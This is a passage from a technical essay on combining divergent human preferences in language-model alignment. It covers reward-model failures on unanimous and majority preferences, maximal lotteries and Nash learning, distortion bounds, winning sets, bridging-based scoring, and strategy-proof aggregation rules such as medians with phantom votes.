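The developer therefore has to record who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues find that a second comparison from the same user is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. They conclude that learning the average reliably, without wasting most of the data, requires separate reward models for different users, which a spatial reward model provides.

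Another of their examples shows what supporters of average reward and supporters of majority rule disagree about. Three equally common types of users each rate summaries of different lengths.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Ordinary training ranks the medium summary first, which Shirali and colleagues describe as promoting mediocrity, since no type likes it strongly. But two of the three types prefer it to the short summary, and two prefer it to the long one, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the median user's favourite when users are ordered by the length they prefer. Whether training has failed here depends on whether a developer should count votes or add up rewards.

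The result in this example also depends on the shape of the rewards. Type A gains 1 from moving from short to medium and 3 from moving from medium to long. With squared distance, losses grow faster further from the ideal point, so a compromise does much better. If the three types had ideal points at long, short and medium, averaging their squared-distance rewards would select the medium summary too. Choosing squared distance therefore partly means choosing to favour compromises, and comparison data may not be rich enough to test that choice.

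Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting one reward by maximum likelihood makes sense if annotators are making noisy guesses about a shared truth, but that people can also disagree because they have different values. In that case, they say, a developer should judge a method by whether it meets stated standards, such as respecting unanimous preferences and matching the majority's ranking where one exists. These standards use only the order of each user's preferences, so they don't require comparing rewards between people.

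They also don't measure how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot used mostly by customers from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits richer students slightly, but poorer students may never learn about a grant that could help them afford college.

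A majority vote gives the same result, and averaging learned rewards might not help. A rich student can reject the information as consistently as a poor one asks for it, and their fitted rewards would then be equally strong. To give the poorer students' needs more weight, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparison data about the consequences. Without it, a majority standard at least doesn't treat consistent choices as a measure of need.

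### When training reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's score separately. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from shared parameters. Changing one score therefore changes others. Ge and colleagues study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley–Terry training, along with a broad family of similar methods, can score response A above response B even when every user prefers B. These methods can also fail to match the majority's ranking even when some weighted sum would match it exactly.

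In a small example with the same structure as their proof, two users always choose the warmer of any two drafts, and a third always chooses the briefer one. The table gives each draft's warmth and brevity relative to the first draft, along with the scores that best fit the users' choices when each pair of drafts appears equally often.

| Draft | Warmth | Brevity | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
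| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.007 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 | 0.88 |

Draft 2 is both warmer and briefer than draft 1, so all three users prefer it, but the model scores it lower. The fitted weights are about 0.10 on warmth and −0.16 on brevity, so the model penalises brevity even though one user wants more of it and the other two don't mind it.

The cause is the other five pairs, on which the users split two to one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits such a split best with a score gap of 0.69, whether the drafts differ by one unit of warmth or by four. Scoring on warmth alone would make draft 4's lead over draft 1 four times as large as draft 3's lead over draft 1. A penalty on brevity makes these leads more equal and so improves the fit on the disputed pairs. It also causes an error on the unanimous pair, but those two drafts are so similar that any moderate weights would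 give them almost the same score. A reward that counted only warmth would have ranked all four drafts as the majority does.

More flexible models don't remove the problem in principle. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both failures persist if the reward can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree. They also prove that a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width can reverse a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the networks behind current language models.

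Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that training a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if at least two users want different things, the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally, and the distance between the two responses is the same in every comparison. The distances between the four drafts vary widely, since the unanimous pair is only 0.14 apart and drafts 1 and 4 are 5 apart. A developer can equalise the distances by rescaling the comparisons, but covering all directions may require new data.

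The reward can fail to match the majority's ranking even with such ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should insist on a match. If 51% of users want one direction and 49% want another, matching the majority means following the first group entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the reward. Many developers would prefer something in between. The median of a divided population on a line also jumps from one group to the other when the majority changes.

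These theorems show that failures can happen, but not how often. A large group of annotators rarely agrees unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace the voters. One response could then be better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) measures the failures on real rankings and proposes a method intended to reduce them. The rankings come from group deliberations in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The method adds an adjustment to each response's weighted sum and requires the adjusted scores to respect the unanimous and majority preferences. It keeps the adjustments small and penalises the weighted sum for each pair that the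 sum alone orders incorrectly. The developer then discards the adjustments, which exist only for responses in the data, and uses the weighted sum to score new responses.

| Share of preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the new method, which trains directly on the majority preferences used to score both methods. Bradley–Terry training fits the individual choices, including those of the minority. The test also reuses the 2,000 training statements, with 768 features to fit them, so it doesn't show how well either method would rank new statements.

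When the majority preferences contain a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues drop enough of these preferences to break it and enforce the rest. In the cycle among $x$, $y$ and $z$, dropping the majority for $z$ over $x$ puts $x$ first, dropping the one for $x$ over $y$ puts $y$ first, and dropping the one for $y$ over $z$ puts $z$ first. All three majorities are two to one, so their size gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

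## What can be chosen when no response beats all the others?

When majority preferences form a cycle, the response that ordinary reward training favors depends on how the developer happens to sample drafts. The developer can instead deliberately pick a central point on the map, choose at random, offer several responses, or look for one that opposing groups both rate well.

### Central points

One option is the yolk's centre, which beats every response more than two yolk radii away. Martin and colleagues give a further reason for choosing it. Suppose the developer knows each ideal point only to within a distance $\varepsilon$, and replaces a response only if some majority would prefer the new one wherever their ideal points lie within that range. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the developer can replace any response in the triangle of users A, B and C. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the yolk's centre is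 the first response the developer can no longer replace, which happens when $\varepsilon$ equals the yolk's radius.

The yolk depends only on which groups form majorities, so its centre can be a poor choice. Suppose groups A, B and C contain 45%, 45% and 10% of the users. Any two groups still form a majority, so the yolk is the same as for three equal groups, with its centre at (2, 1.24). Groups A and B both prefer a response at (2, 0), which beats the centre by 90% to 10%.

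The geometric median is the point with the lowest total distance to the users' ideal points. Each user in effect pulls the response towards their ideal point with the same force, however far away it is, and the total distance is lowest where the pulls cancel. For three equal groups, the pulls cancel where the directions to A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, at (2, 1.15).

If some point on the map is a Condorcet winner, it is also the geometric median. The distance between a user and a response is proportional to the average distance between their projections onto lines in all directions. On each line, the median position minimises the total distance to the users. If every median line passes through one point, that point is at the median in every direction, so it also minimises the total distance on the map. The mean can differ from the Condorcet winner, as in the example of the 60 users who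 want direct answers and the 40 who want caveats.

A third option is the minimax point, also called the Simpson–Kramer point. For each response, the developer finds the largest share of users that any rival could win against it, and picks the response for which this share is smallest. The method needs only vote shares, so it works on a list of drafts without a spatial map.

The table compares the three points and the mean. In the middle column, user C has moved much further away.

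| Rule | Equal groups | C moved to (2, 40) | Groups of 45%, 45% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolk's centre | (2, 1.24) | (2, 1.90) | (2, 1.24) |
| Geometric median | (2, 1.15) | (2, 1.15) | (2, 0.22) |
| Mean | (2, 1.33) | (2, 13.33) | (2, 0.40) |
| Minimax | whole triangle | whole triangle | side AB |

The geometric median depends on group sizes but not on how far C has moved. It relies on a unit of distance meaning the same thing for every user, which can't be confirmed from comparison data.

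Minimax can't single out a response when the three groups are equal. Every response in the triangle loses to some rival by two to one, but none loses by three to nothing, so they all tie. With the unequal groups, any response on the side AB loses by at most 55% to 45%, and any other response loses by at least 90% to 10%. Minimax therefore selects the whole side AB rather than one point on it, and group C's preferences count only to break ties between A and B.

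If only the drafts $x$, $y$ and $z$ are available, $x$ is nearest to the yolk's centre, and minimax leaves a three-way tie. The total distances from the users are 8.11 for $x$, 8.12 for $y$ and 8.38 for $z$. The total for $x$ is the lowest by only 0.01, which is a weak reason to choose it when two of the three users prefer $z$ to $x$.

### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery replaces the single response with a set of probabilities. Let $M(x,y)$ be the majority margin of $x$ over $y$, the share of users who prefer $x$ minus the share who prefer $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

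$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

So no response or other lottery beats the lottery on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that every finite menu has at least one maximal lottery.

In the cycle among the three drafts, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each with a margin of one-third. The condition gives one inequality for each draft:

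- against $x$, $p(z) \ge p(y)$;
- against $y$, $p(x) \ge p(z)$;
- against $z$, $p(y) \ge p(x)$.

All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each draft a third of the time.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a maximal lottery randomises exactly when there is no such winner, and that it then mixes at least three responses if no pair ties. A lottery over only two would lose to whichever of them beats the other.

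*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage method for training a language model towards such a lottery.

1. The developer trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it never has to give a response a score of its own.
2. The language model then plays a game against an opponent. Both answer the same prompt, and the language model's reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer its answer.

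Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

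They also tested this by training a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, a lottery method of this family produced a model that named each colour about a third of the time. Ordinary reward training produced a model that always named green, although nothing in the preferences favoured green. In a second population, three in five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. Ordinary training settled on red, and the lottery method settled on blue, the majority's favourite. Because the test used only one prompt with three one-word answers, it checks that the theory works in code but doesn't provide evidence about real conversations.

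Nash learning also avoids reward training's sensitivity to sampling. The share of users who prefer $x$ to $y$ doesn't depend on how often the developer asks users to compare them, so with enough data on every pair, sampling some pairs more often than others doesn't change the lottery.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the lottery reflects a divided population better. In their example, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If one type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the equilibrium gives two of the responses 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time. Reward training picks a single response, and switches to a different one if the first type becomes slightly more common than the others.

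But a maximal lottery doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. With groups of 45%, 45% and 10%, the drafts have these results:

| Draft | Favourite of | Beats | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | A (45%) | $y$, by 55% to 45% | 80% |
| $y$ | B (45%) | $z$, by 90% to 10% | 10% |
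| $z$ | C (10%) | $x$, by 55% to 45% | 10% |

Groups A and B are the same size, but A gets its favourite eight times as often. Draft $x$ does well because the only draft that beats it, $z$, loses heavily to $y$. If just 51% of users agree on a favourite, the lottery always picks it, whatever the other 49% prefer.

The lottery can also change suddenly when a vote is close. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery but that near-copies can, however similar they are. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are the only responses and 50.1% of users prefer $x$, the lottery always picks $x$. If the developer then adds a rewording of $y$ that 50.1% prefer to $x$ and most prefer to the original $y$, the lottery always picks the rewording.

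### How far from the centre can a random choice fall?

Randomising will not produce a response far from what most users want if the yolk is small. McKelvey claimed that the uncovered set contains the equilibrium outcomes of two-candidate competition even when the candidates choose their positions at random. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton proved this in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections* (2002), and their proof allows for infinitely many positions. Every uncovered response is within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. In a large centred population with a yolk radius of 0.03 standard deviations, all the random choices would therefore be within 0.12 standard deviations of the centre, and users would hardly notice the randomness.

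The result that Banks and colleagues state for elections doesn't carry over directly to Nash learning, because it concerns parties that care only about winning, while Nash learning also rewards the size of a majority. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each by 60% to 40%. A fourth response, $d$, loses to $a$ and $c$ by the same margin but beats $b$ by 80% to 20%. Then $a$ covers $d$, because it beats both $d$ and the only response that $d$ beats. But $d$ has a positive average margin against an even mixture of the other three, so the maximal lottery must include it.

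A weaker limit follows from the definition of a maximal lottery. Take any available response $c$, such as one at the yolk's centre. Suppose no rival beats $c$ by a margin of more than $m$, and every response in some outer region loses to $c$ by at least $L$. The lottery's average margin against $c$ can't be negative, so the probability $q$ of an outer response must satisfy $qL \le (1-q)m$, which gives

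$$q \le \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

For example, suppose users are roughly normally distributed and no response wins more than 51% of the vote against $c$, so $m$ is 0.02. A response more than one standard deviation from $c$ loses to $c$ by at least about 69% to 31%, so $L$ is 0.38. The lottery then picks responses that far from $c$ at most 5% of the time.

The equilibrium lottery never picks a response that all users like less than another available one. If it did, replacing the worse response with the better one would give a lottery that does at least as well against every rival and beats the original. A model trained to the equilibrium would therefore never give the response at (6.9, 5.3) if $x$, $y$ or $z$ were available, although a series of majority votes can lead there.

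When users form clusters, none of this keeps the responses close together. The three drafts in the cycle are between 2.7 and 3.2 units apart, and the lottery picks each equally often.

### The problem of inconsistent answers

If a model chooses its response at random, two people who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason connected with either of them. This matters little if they asked for a poem, but it is much worse if the model helps one person with a borderline request and refuses another. Anyone it refuses could also ask again until it agrees.

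A defender of lotteries can reply that the developer could draw a response once, for everybody or for each user, and keep it as the default until the next release. The rule would then be consistent, and no draft would have had a built-in advantage. Where variety is harmless, a new draw for each conversation may even be useful. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from a mixture of policies counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring responses, especially in creative work.

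I find the single draw convincing when people must share one rule and each option has a majority against it. Some people will lose whichever option is chosen, and choosing by chance is at least as fair as letting the developer's sampling habits decide. I find the draw less convincing if the model can produce a compromise.

The average position of the three drafts is (2, 1.33). If a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal point, we can compare each user's expected loss from the lottery with their loss from a response at that average position.

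| User | Lottery over $x$, $y$ and $z$ | Response at (2, 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.50 | 5.78 |
| B | 8.50 | 5.78 |
| C | 9.83 | 7.11 |

All three users prefer the compromise by the same amount, because the difference is the spread of the drafts around their average. If losses grew in proportion to distance, they would still prefer it. If the developer adds this response to the menu, it beats each of the three drafts by two votes to one and becomes the Condorcet winner. It would still lose to other points on the map, such as (2, −1.2), if the model could produce them. But a developer who finds a cycle should try writing a draft in the middle before choosing at random.

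### How much average reward can a rule lose?

There is also an argument for lotteries based on average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. It defines a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any response could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of it.

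Users choose by a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big).$$

The number $\eta$ measures how reliably users pick the response with the higher utility. If one response has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, a user picks the better one 73% of the time when $\eta$ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when $\eta$ is 5.

For large $\eta$ and unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues find that the response with the highest Borda score, which ordinary reward training favours, has a distortion between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$. A maximal lottery has a distortion of about $\eta/2$. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case if each user supplies only one comparison.

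The proof for the lottery is short. Let $t$ be the expected margin by which a response worth 1 beats a response worth 0, which equals $2\sigma(\eta) - 1$. For a user who gives two responses utilities $u$ and $v$, the first response's expected margin is at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,u - t\,v,$$

because the curve that turns utility gaps into margins has a slope of at most $\eta/2$ and, for gaps between 0 and 1, never falls below a straight line of slope $t$. Now compare the lottery with the best response. The lottery's average margin is at least zero. Averaging the bound over users therefore gives

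$$\frac{\text{best average utility}}{\text{lottery's average utility}} \le \frac{\eta}{2t}.$$

| $\eta$ | Distortion of the maximal lottery |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1.08 |
| 2 | at most 1.31 |
| 5 | at most 2.53 |
| 10 | at most 5.00 |

More reliable users make the guarantee worse because their choices show less about how much they care. A user who picks $x$ 60% of the time probably doesn't care much, but a user who always picks the better response gives the same answers whether the difference is trivial or enormous.

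Developers normally also limit how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this limit, relative to the best policy that also respects it, while the distortion of ordinary reward training can grow exponentially with $\eta$. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this comparison is too harsh on reward training, because the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the original model tends to write. If the two match, and the developer caps extreme rewards, ordinary training has a distortion of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Collecting comparisons on the model's own drafts may therefore achieve much of Nash learning's guarantee for average reward, though it wouldn't make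 training follow majority preferences.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts, which can't be learned from comparisons. If the best response has an average utility of 0.2 and the chosen one has 0.1, the ratio is 2. Adding 0.8 to every utility keeps the gap at 0.1 but lowers the ratio to 1.11. I would therefore use these results to rank methods, not to measure how much users lose.

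A lottery that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the lottery depend on the user's groups, which may overlap. Their method learns from one comparison per user and gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Because the method personalises responses, it doesn't help with outputs that everyone must share.

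### When users and responses share a space

Much stronger guarantees are possible if users' losses are their distances from responses on a map, and users always pick the closer of two responses. The metric distortion is then the total distance of users from the chosen response, divided by the lowest such total for any available response.

Suppose $b$ has the lowest total distance and $w$ beats it in a majority vote. Then the total distance to $w$ is at most three times the total distance to $b$.

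1. A user who prefers $w$ is at least as far from $b$ as from $w$, so their distance from $b$ is at least half the distance between the two responses.
2. A user who prefers $b$ is further from $w$, but by no more than the distance between the two responses.
3. Pair each user who prefers $b$ with a different user who prefers $w$. The first user's extra distance is at most twice the second user's distance from $b$.
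4. Adding up the pairs, the extra distance is at most twice the total distance to $b$.

A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so its metric distortion is at most 3. No rule that picks a single response from votes alone can guarantee less. Suppose $w$ and $b$ are 1 unit apart, half the users are at $b$, and the other half are almost midway but slightly closer to $w$. The vote is a tie, yet the total distance to $w$ is about three times the total to $b$. The votes would be the same if half the users were at $w$ and the other half were almost midway but slightly closer to $b$, but then $w$ would be better by the same factor.

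Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah showed in 2020 that a suitable voting rule keeps the distortion at or below 3 even when there is no Condorcet winner. Without a shared space, no voting rule can guarantee a constant limit for users who choose this reliably. Gölz and colleagues note that the distortion then grows at least with the square root of the number of responses, even for rules that randomise.

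The map helps because users' positions determine both which response they prefer and how strongly. A user who prefers $w$ can't be very close to $b$, so choosing $w$ can't be disastrous for everyone. The figure of 3 depends on using plain distance. With squared distance, the tied-vote example already gives a ratio of 5.

A developer who trusts a learned map doesn't need a voting rule for this purpose, because they can add up the distances and choose the response with the lowest total. The guarantee matters more to a developer who thinks users have positions in some space but doubts the fitted positions. In the running example, the worst of the three drafts has a total distance only 3% above the best, so choosing any draft in the cycle gives nearly the same total.

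### Offering several responses

A chatbot can sometimes show a few drafts and let each user pick. The drafts form a Condorcet winning set if, for every response outside the set, more than half the users each prefer at least one of the drafts to it. A Condorcet winner forms such a set by itself.

In the cycle, any two drafts form a winning set. If the developer offers $x$ and $y$, user A prefers $x$ to $z$ and user B prefers $y$ to $z$, so $z$ can't attract a majority. Two responses are enough even if the model can produce any point on the map, because the developer can offer responses at A's and B's ideal points, and neither user will want anything else.

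*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, 2024) reports that at most five responses are needed in any election, however many voters there are and whatever they prefer, and that no known election needs more than three. It proves that four are enough in two dimensions when voters measure distance by adding up the differences on each axis, or by taking the largest difference.

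1. Draw a vertical line at the median of the users' first coordinates and a horizontal line at the median of their second coordinates.
2. In each of the four quarters, choose the response nearest to the point where the lines cross.
3. Each chosen response beats every other response in its own quarter, so any response outside the set loses to a member of it.

This proof doesn't cover straight-line distance, which spatial reward models use, so only the general limit of five applies to them. Lassota and colleagues also show that a space with enough dimensions can represent any collection of rankings. Giving users positions in a 64-dimensional space therefore puts little restriction on how they can rank ten drafts.

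A winning set protects a majority but can leave out smaller groups. If 51% of users share a favourite, that response is a winning set by itself, and the other 49% may find nothing they like. A developer who wants to serve them has to add responses for them. Offering several responses also gives users more to read, and it doesn't help when the output is public or when the question is whether the model should refuse.

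### Responses that opposing groups both like

Community Notes on X has to choose public texts for a divided audience. Its model predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\mu + \ell_u + q_n + a_u b_n,$$

where the terms are, in order, the general level, the rater's leniency, the note's quality, and the match between the rater's position $a_u$ and the note's position $b_n$. The system fits all these numbers to the ratings together, but only $q_n$ decides whether it publishes the note.

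Suppose 80% of raters are at −1 and 20% are at 1, and the general level and leniency are zero. A rating of 1 means the rater found the note helpful, and 0 means they didn't.

| Note | Average rating at −1 | Average rating at 1 | Overall average | Quality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bridging | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The partisan note has the higher overall average, but the positions explain much of its support. A note's quality term is the rating the model predicts from someone at position 0, halfway between the two camps. The bridging note has the higher quality term because both camps like it, and the size of the larger camp doesn't affect this term.

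The result depends on where zero is. Moving zero to the average rater, at −0.6 on the original scale, would make the partisan note's quality 0.8, the same as its overall average, without changing any predicted ratings. The ratings alone therefore can't determine where zero should be. The fitting procedure determines this by penalising large numbers. Community Notes penalises the quality term more heavily than the positions, so a note gets a high quality score mainly when the positions can't explain its ratings.

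A developer whose spatial reward model includes a shared quality term could rank drafts by that term alone. That would work best when camps disagree about tone or politics but recognise the same errors. If every draft pleases only one camp, all the quality terms will be low. Community Notes can then leave a post without a note, but a chatbot still needs a default response, even if it is a refusal.

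## Can users gain by misreporting their preferences?

A user who knows how the developer will combine everyone's preferences may get a better result by lying about their own. A rule is strategy-proof if no user can gain by lying, whatever the other users report.

The mean is not strategy-proof. Suppose the five users' ideal points on the scale of detail are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, and the developer chooses the mean of the points they report. If everyone is honest, the result is 0.44. If the user at 0.8 reports 2.6 instead, the mean becomes 0.8. Even if the scale stops at 1, the same user can raise the mean to 0.48 by reporting 1.

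The median of the five is 0.3, and the user at 0.8 can't gain by misreporting. Any report above 0.3 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 0.3 can only move it down, further from 0.8. The same reasoning applies in reverse to users to the left of the median, and the median user already has their favourite.

Economists describe this with an option set, or menu, which contains every result a user could bring about while the other reports stay fixed. Under the median, the menu of the user at 0.8 runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and an honest report gives them 0.3, the best point on it. Under the mean, the menu is the whole line, so they could get 0.8, but an honest report gives them 0.44.

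With an even number of users, a developer might take the point halfway between the two middle reports. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that users can then gain by misreporting. If two users prefer 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, but the user who prefers 0 can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Always choosing the lower of the two middle reports avoids the problem.

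### Phantom votes

Moulin's 1980 theorem describes all the strategy-proof rules on a line that meet two further conditions. The rule must treat users alike, and it must never select a response if everyone prefers some other one. As Nakada and Yoshimura state the theorem, a rule for $n$ users with single-peaked preferences meets all three requirements if and only if it selects

$$\text{median}(a_1, \dots, a_n, b_1, \dots, b_{n-1}),$$

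where $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the reported ideal points and $b_1, \dots, b_{n-1}$ are positions that the developer fixes in advance. People call these fixed positions phantom votes.

Phantoms don't give users a reason to misreport, because the phantoms' positions don't depend on what users report. A user to the right of the combined median can still move it only by reporting a position to its left, which moves the median further from the user's true position. The choice of phantoms does change the result, as the table shows for the five users on a scale from 0 to 1.

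| Four phantoms | Result | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | Selects the ordinary median |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | Keeps 0.5 unless four users want to move the same way |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Selects the lowest ideal point |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | Selects a compromise between the median and the mean |

Putting the phantoms at 0.5 works like treating 0.5 as the current response and requiring a larger majority to change it. If the developer instead uses the mean and every user exaggerates as far as the scale allows, three users report 0 and two report 1, so the result is again 0.4. No user could then get a better result by changing their own report. Evenly spaced phantoms also give 0.4, but with users reporting honestly.

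Chan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* that dropping the requirement about unanimous preferences allows two more phantoms, for a total of $n+1$. Some of the extra rules ignore users altogether. For example, if there are five users and all six phantoms are at 0.5, the result is always 0.5. This rule is also strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness alone is not much reason to choose a rule.

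### Several dimensions

The coordinatewise median, which takes a separate median on each axis, remains strategy-proof under Euclidean preferences. For users A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (2, 4), it selects (2, 0). User C would like much more formality, but A and B both report 0 on that axis, so C can't change that coordinate. C can only move the result along the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and (2, 0) is already the closest point on it to C's ideal.

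Two users can both gain by misreporting together. If A and C both report (0.4, 0.8), two of the three values on each axis match, so that point becomes the result. A's distance falls from 2 to 0.89 and C's from 4 to 3.58. Any majority that prefers another point can do the same, so taking a separate median on each axis doesn't remove the instability of majority rule if users can coordinate. On a line, no group can gain this way, because no majority prefers another point to the median.

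Requiring strategy-proofness leaves very little choice of rule. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1983) considers voters with separable preferences, who may care about the axes to different degrees even if they share an ideal point. It shows that if a strategy-proof rule always chooses the voters' ideal point when they all share one, it must consist of a separate one-dimensional rule for each axis.

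Euclidean preferences are a narrower class, because everyone with the same ideal point ranks all responses identically. This could in principle allow more strategy-proof rules. Euclidean preferences also don't favor any particular axes. Even so, Kim and Roush (1984) show in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* that in the plane, every continuous strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike is a coordinatewise median with phantoms, for some choice of axes.

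Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends this to any number of dimensions under four conditions:

- The rule treats users alike.
- If all users report the same point, the rule selects it.
- If all users move by the same amount, so does the result.
- No single user can move the result arbitrarily far.

A strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions must use one fixed set of perpendicular axes and, on each axis, choose the report at a fixed rank, such as the third-lowest.

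This is awkward for a learned preference space, whose axes are arbitrary. A developer might prefer a rule that selects the same response however the map is rotated, but Jia's theorem implies that no such rule can meet the four conditions and be strategy-proof. The yolk's centre, for example, doesn't depend on the axes, so users must sometimes be able to manipulate a rule that selects it. In the triangle, A can report (−4, −4) instead of (0, 0). The centre then moves from (2, 1.24) to (1.71, 0.76), and its distance from A's true position falls from 2.35 to 1.87.

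### The cost of truthfulness

In three or more dimensions, strategy-proofness also conflicts with efficiency. The three users each wanted a different one of humour, sources and warnings. Taking the median on each dimension separately gave them none of these, although all three users preferred a mixture. According to Kim and Roush, no continuous strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike can always avoid such results with that many dimensions.

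The loss has a limit. Jia reports a 2025 result by Nikolai Gravin and Jia that the users' total distance from the coordinatewise median is at most

$$\sqrt{6\sqrt{3}-8} \approx 1.55$$

times the lowest possible total, in any number of dimensions. In the triangle, the total is 8 at (2, 0) and 7.46 at the best point, so the cost is about 7%. For the three users with different favourite features, it is 22%.

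Jia proves that with three or more users, no other strategy-proof rule that treats them alike has a better worst case. With few users, a rule that treats them unequally can do better. For example, with four users in three or more dimensions, counting one user's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. This advantage disappears as the number of users grows.

### Manipulating the geometric median

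The geometric median is the point with the lowest total distance to the reports. It resists the exaggeration that works on the mean, because every report pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) note in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* that moving a report directly away from the geometric median does not change the result.

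A user can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. Suppose one user is at (0, 0), another is at (0, 4), and a third is very far to the right. Three equal forces balance only if they are 120 degrees apart, which puts the geometric median at (1.15, 2). If the user at (0, 4) reports (0, 6), the median moves to (1.73, 3). That user's distance from the result falls from 2.31 to 2, so if they report honestly, they end up about 15% further away than necessary. This example is adapted from El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

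They also prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large when the other users' positions are almost on a line, because the result then moves much more easily in some directions than in others. A user gains most by reporting a position nearer to that line. If many users do this, the reports become even more concentrated on the most polarised issue, which strengthens the incentive to misreport preferences on the other issues.

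For a large random sample from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues find an upper limit on the ratio that depends on how unevenly the geometric median responds to pulls in different directions. If it responds equally in all directions, the advantage of lying vanishes as the sample grows. Even a large ratio means only a small absolute gain when there are thousands of users, because one user can barely move the geometric median. Lying can therefore make a big proportional difference only to someone who is already very close to it.

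### When the model can't produce every response

The coordinatewise median is strategy-proof only if the developer can deliver the point it selects. Suppose the developer can choose only among the drafts $x$, $y$ and $z$, and picks the one nearest to the coordinatewise median. With honest reports, the median is (2, 0) and the nearest draft is $y$, which C likes least. If C reports (0, 4), the median moves to (0, 0) and the nearest draft is $x$, which C prefers to $y$.

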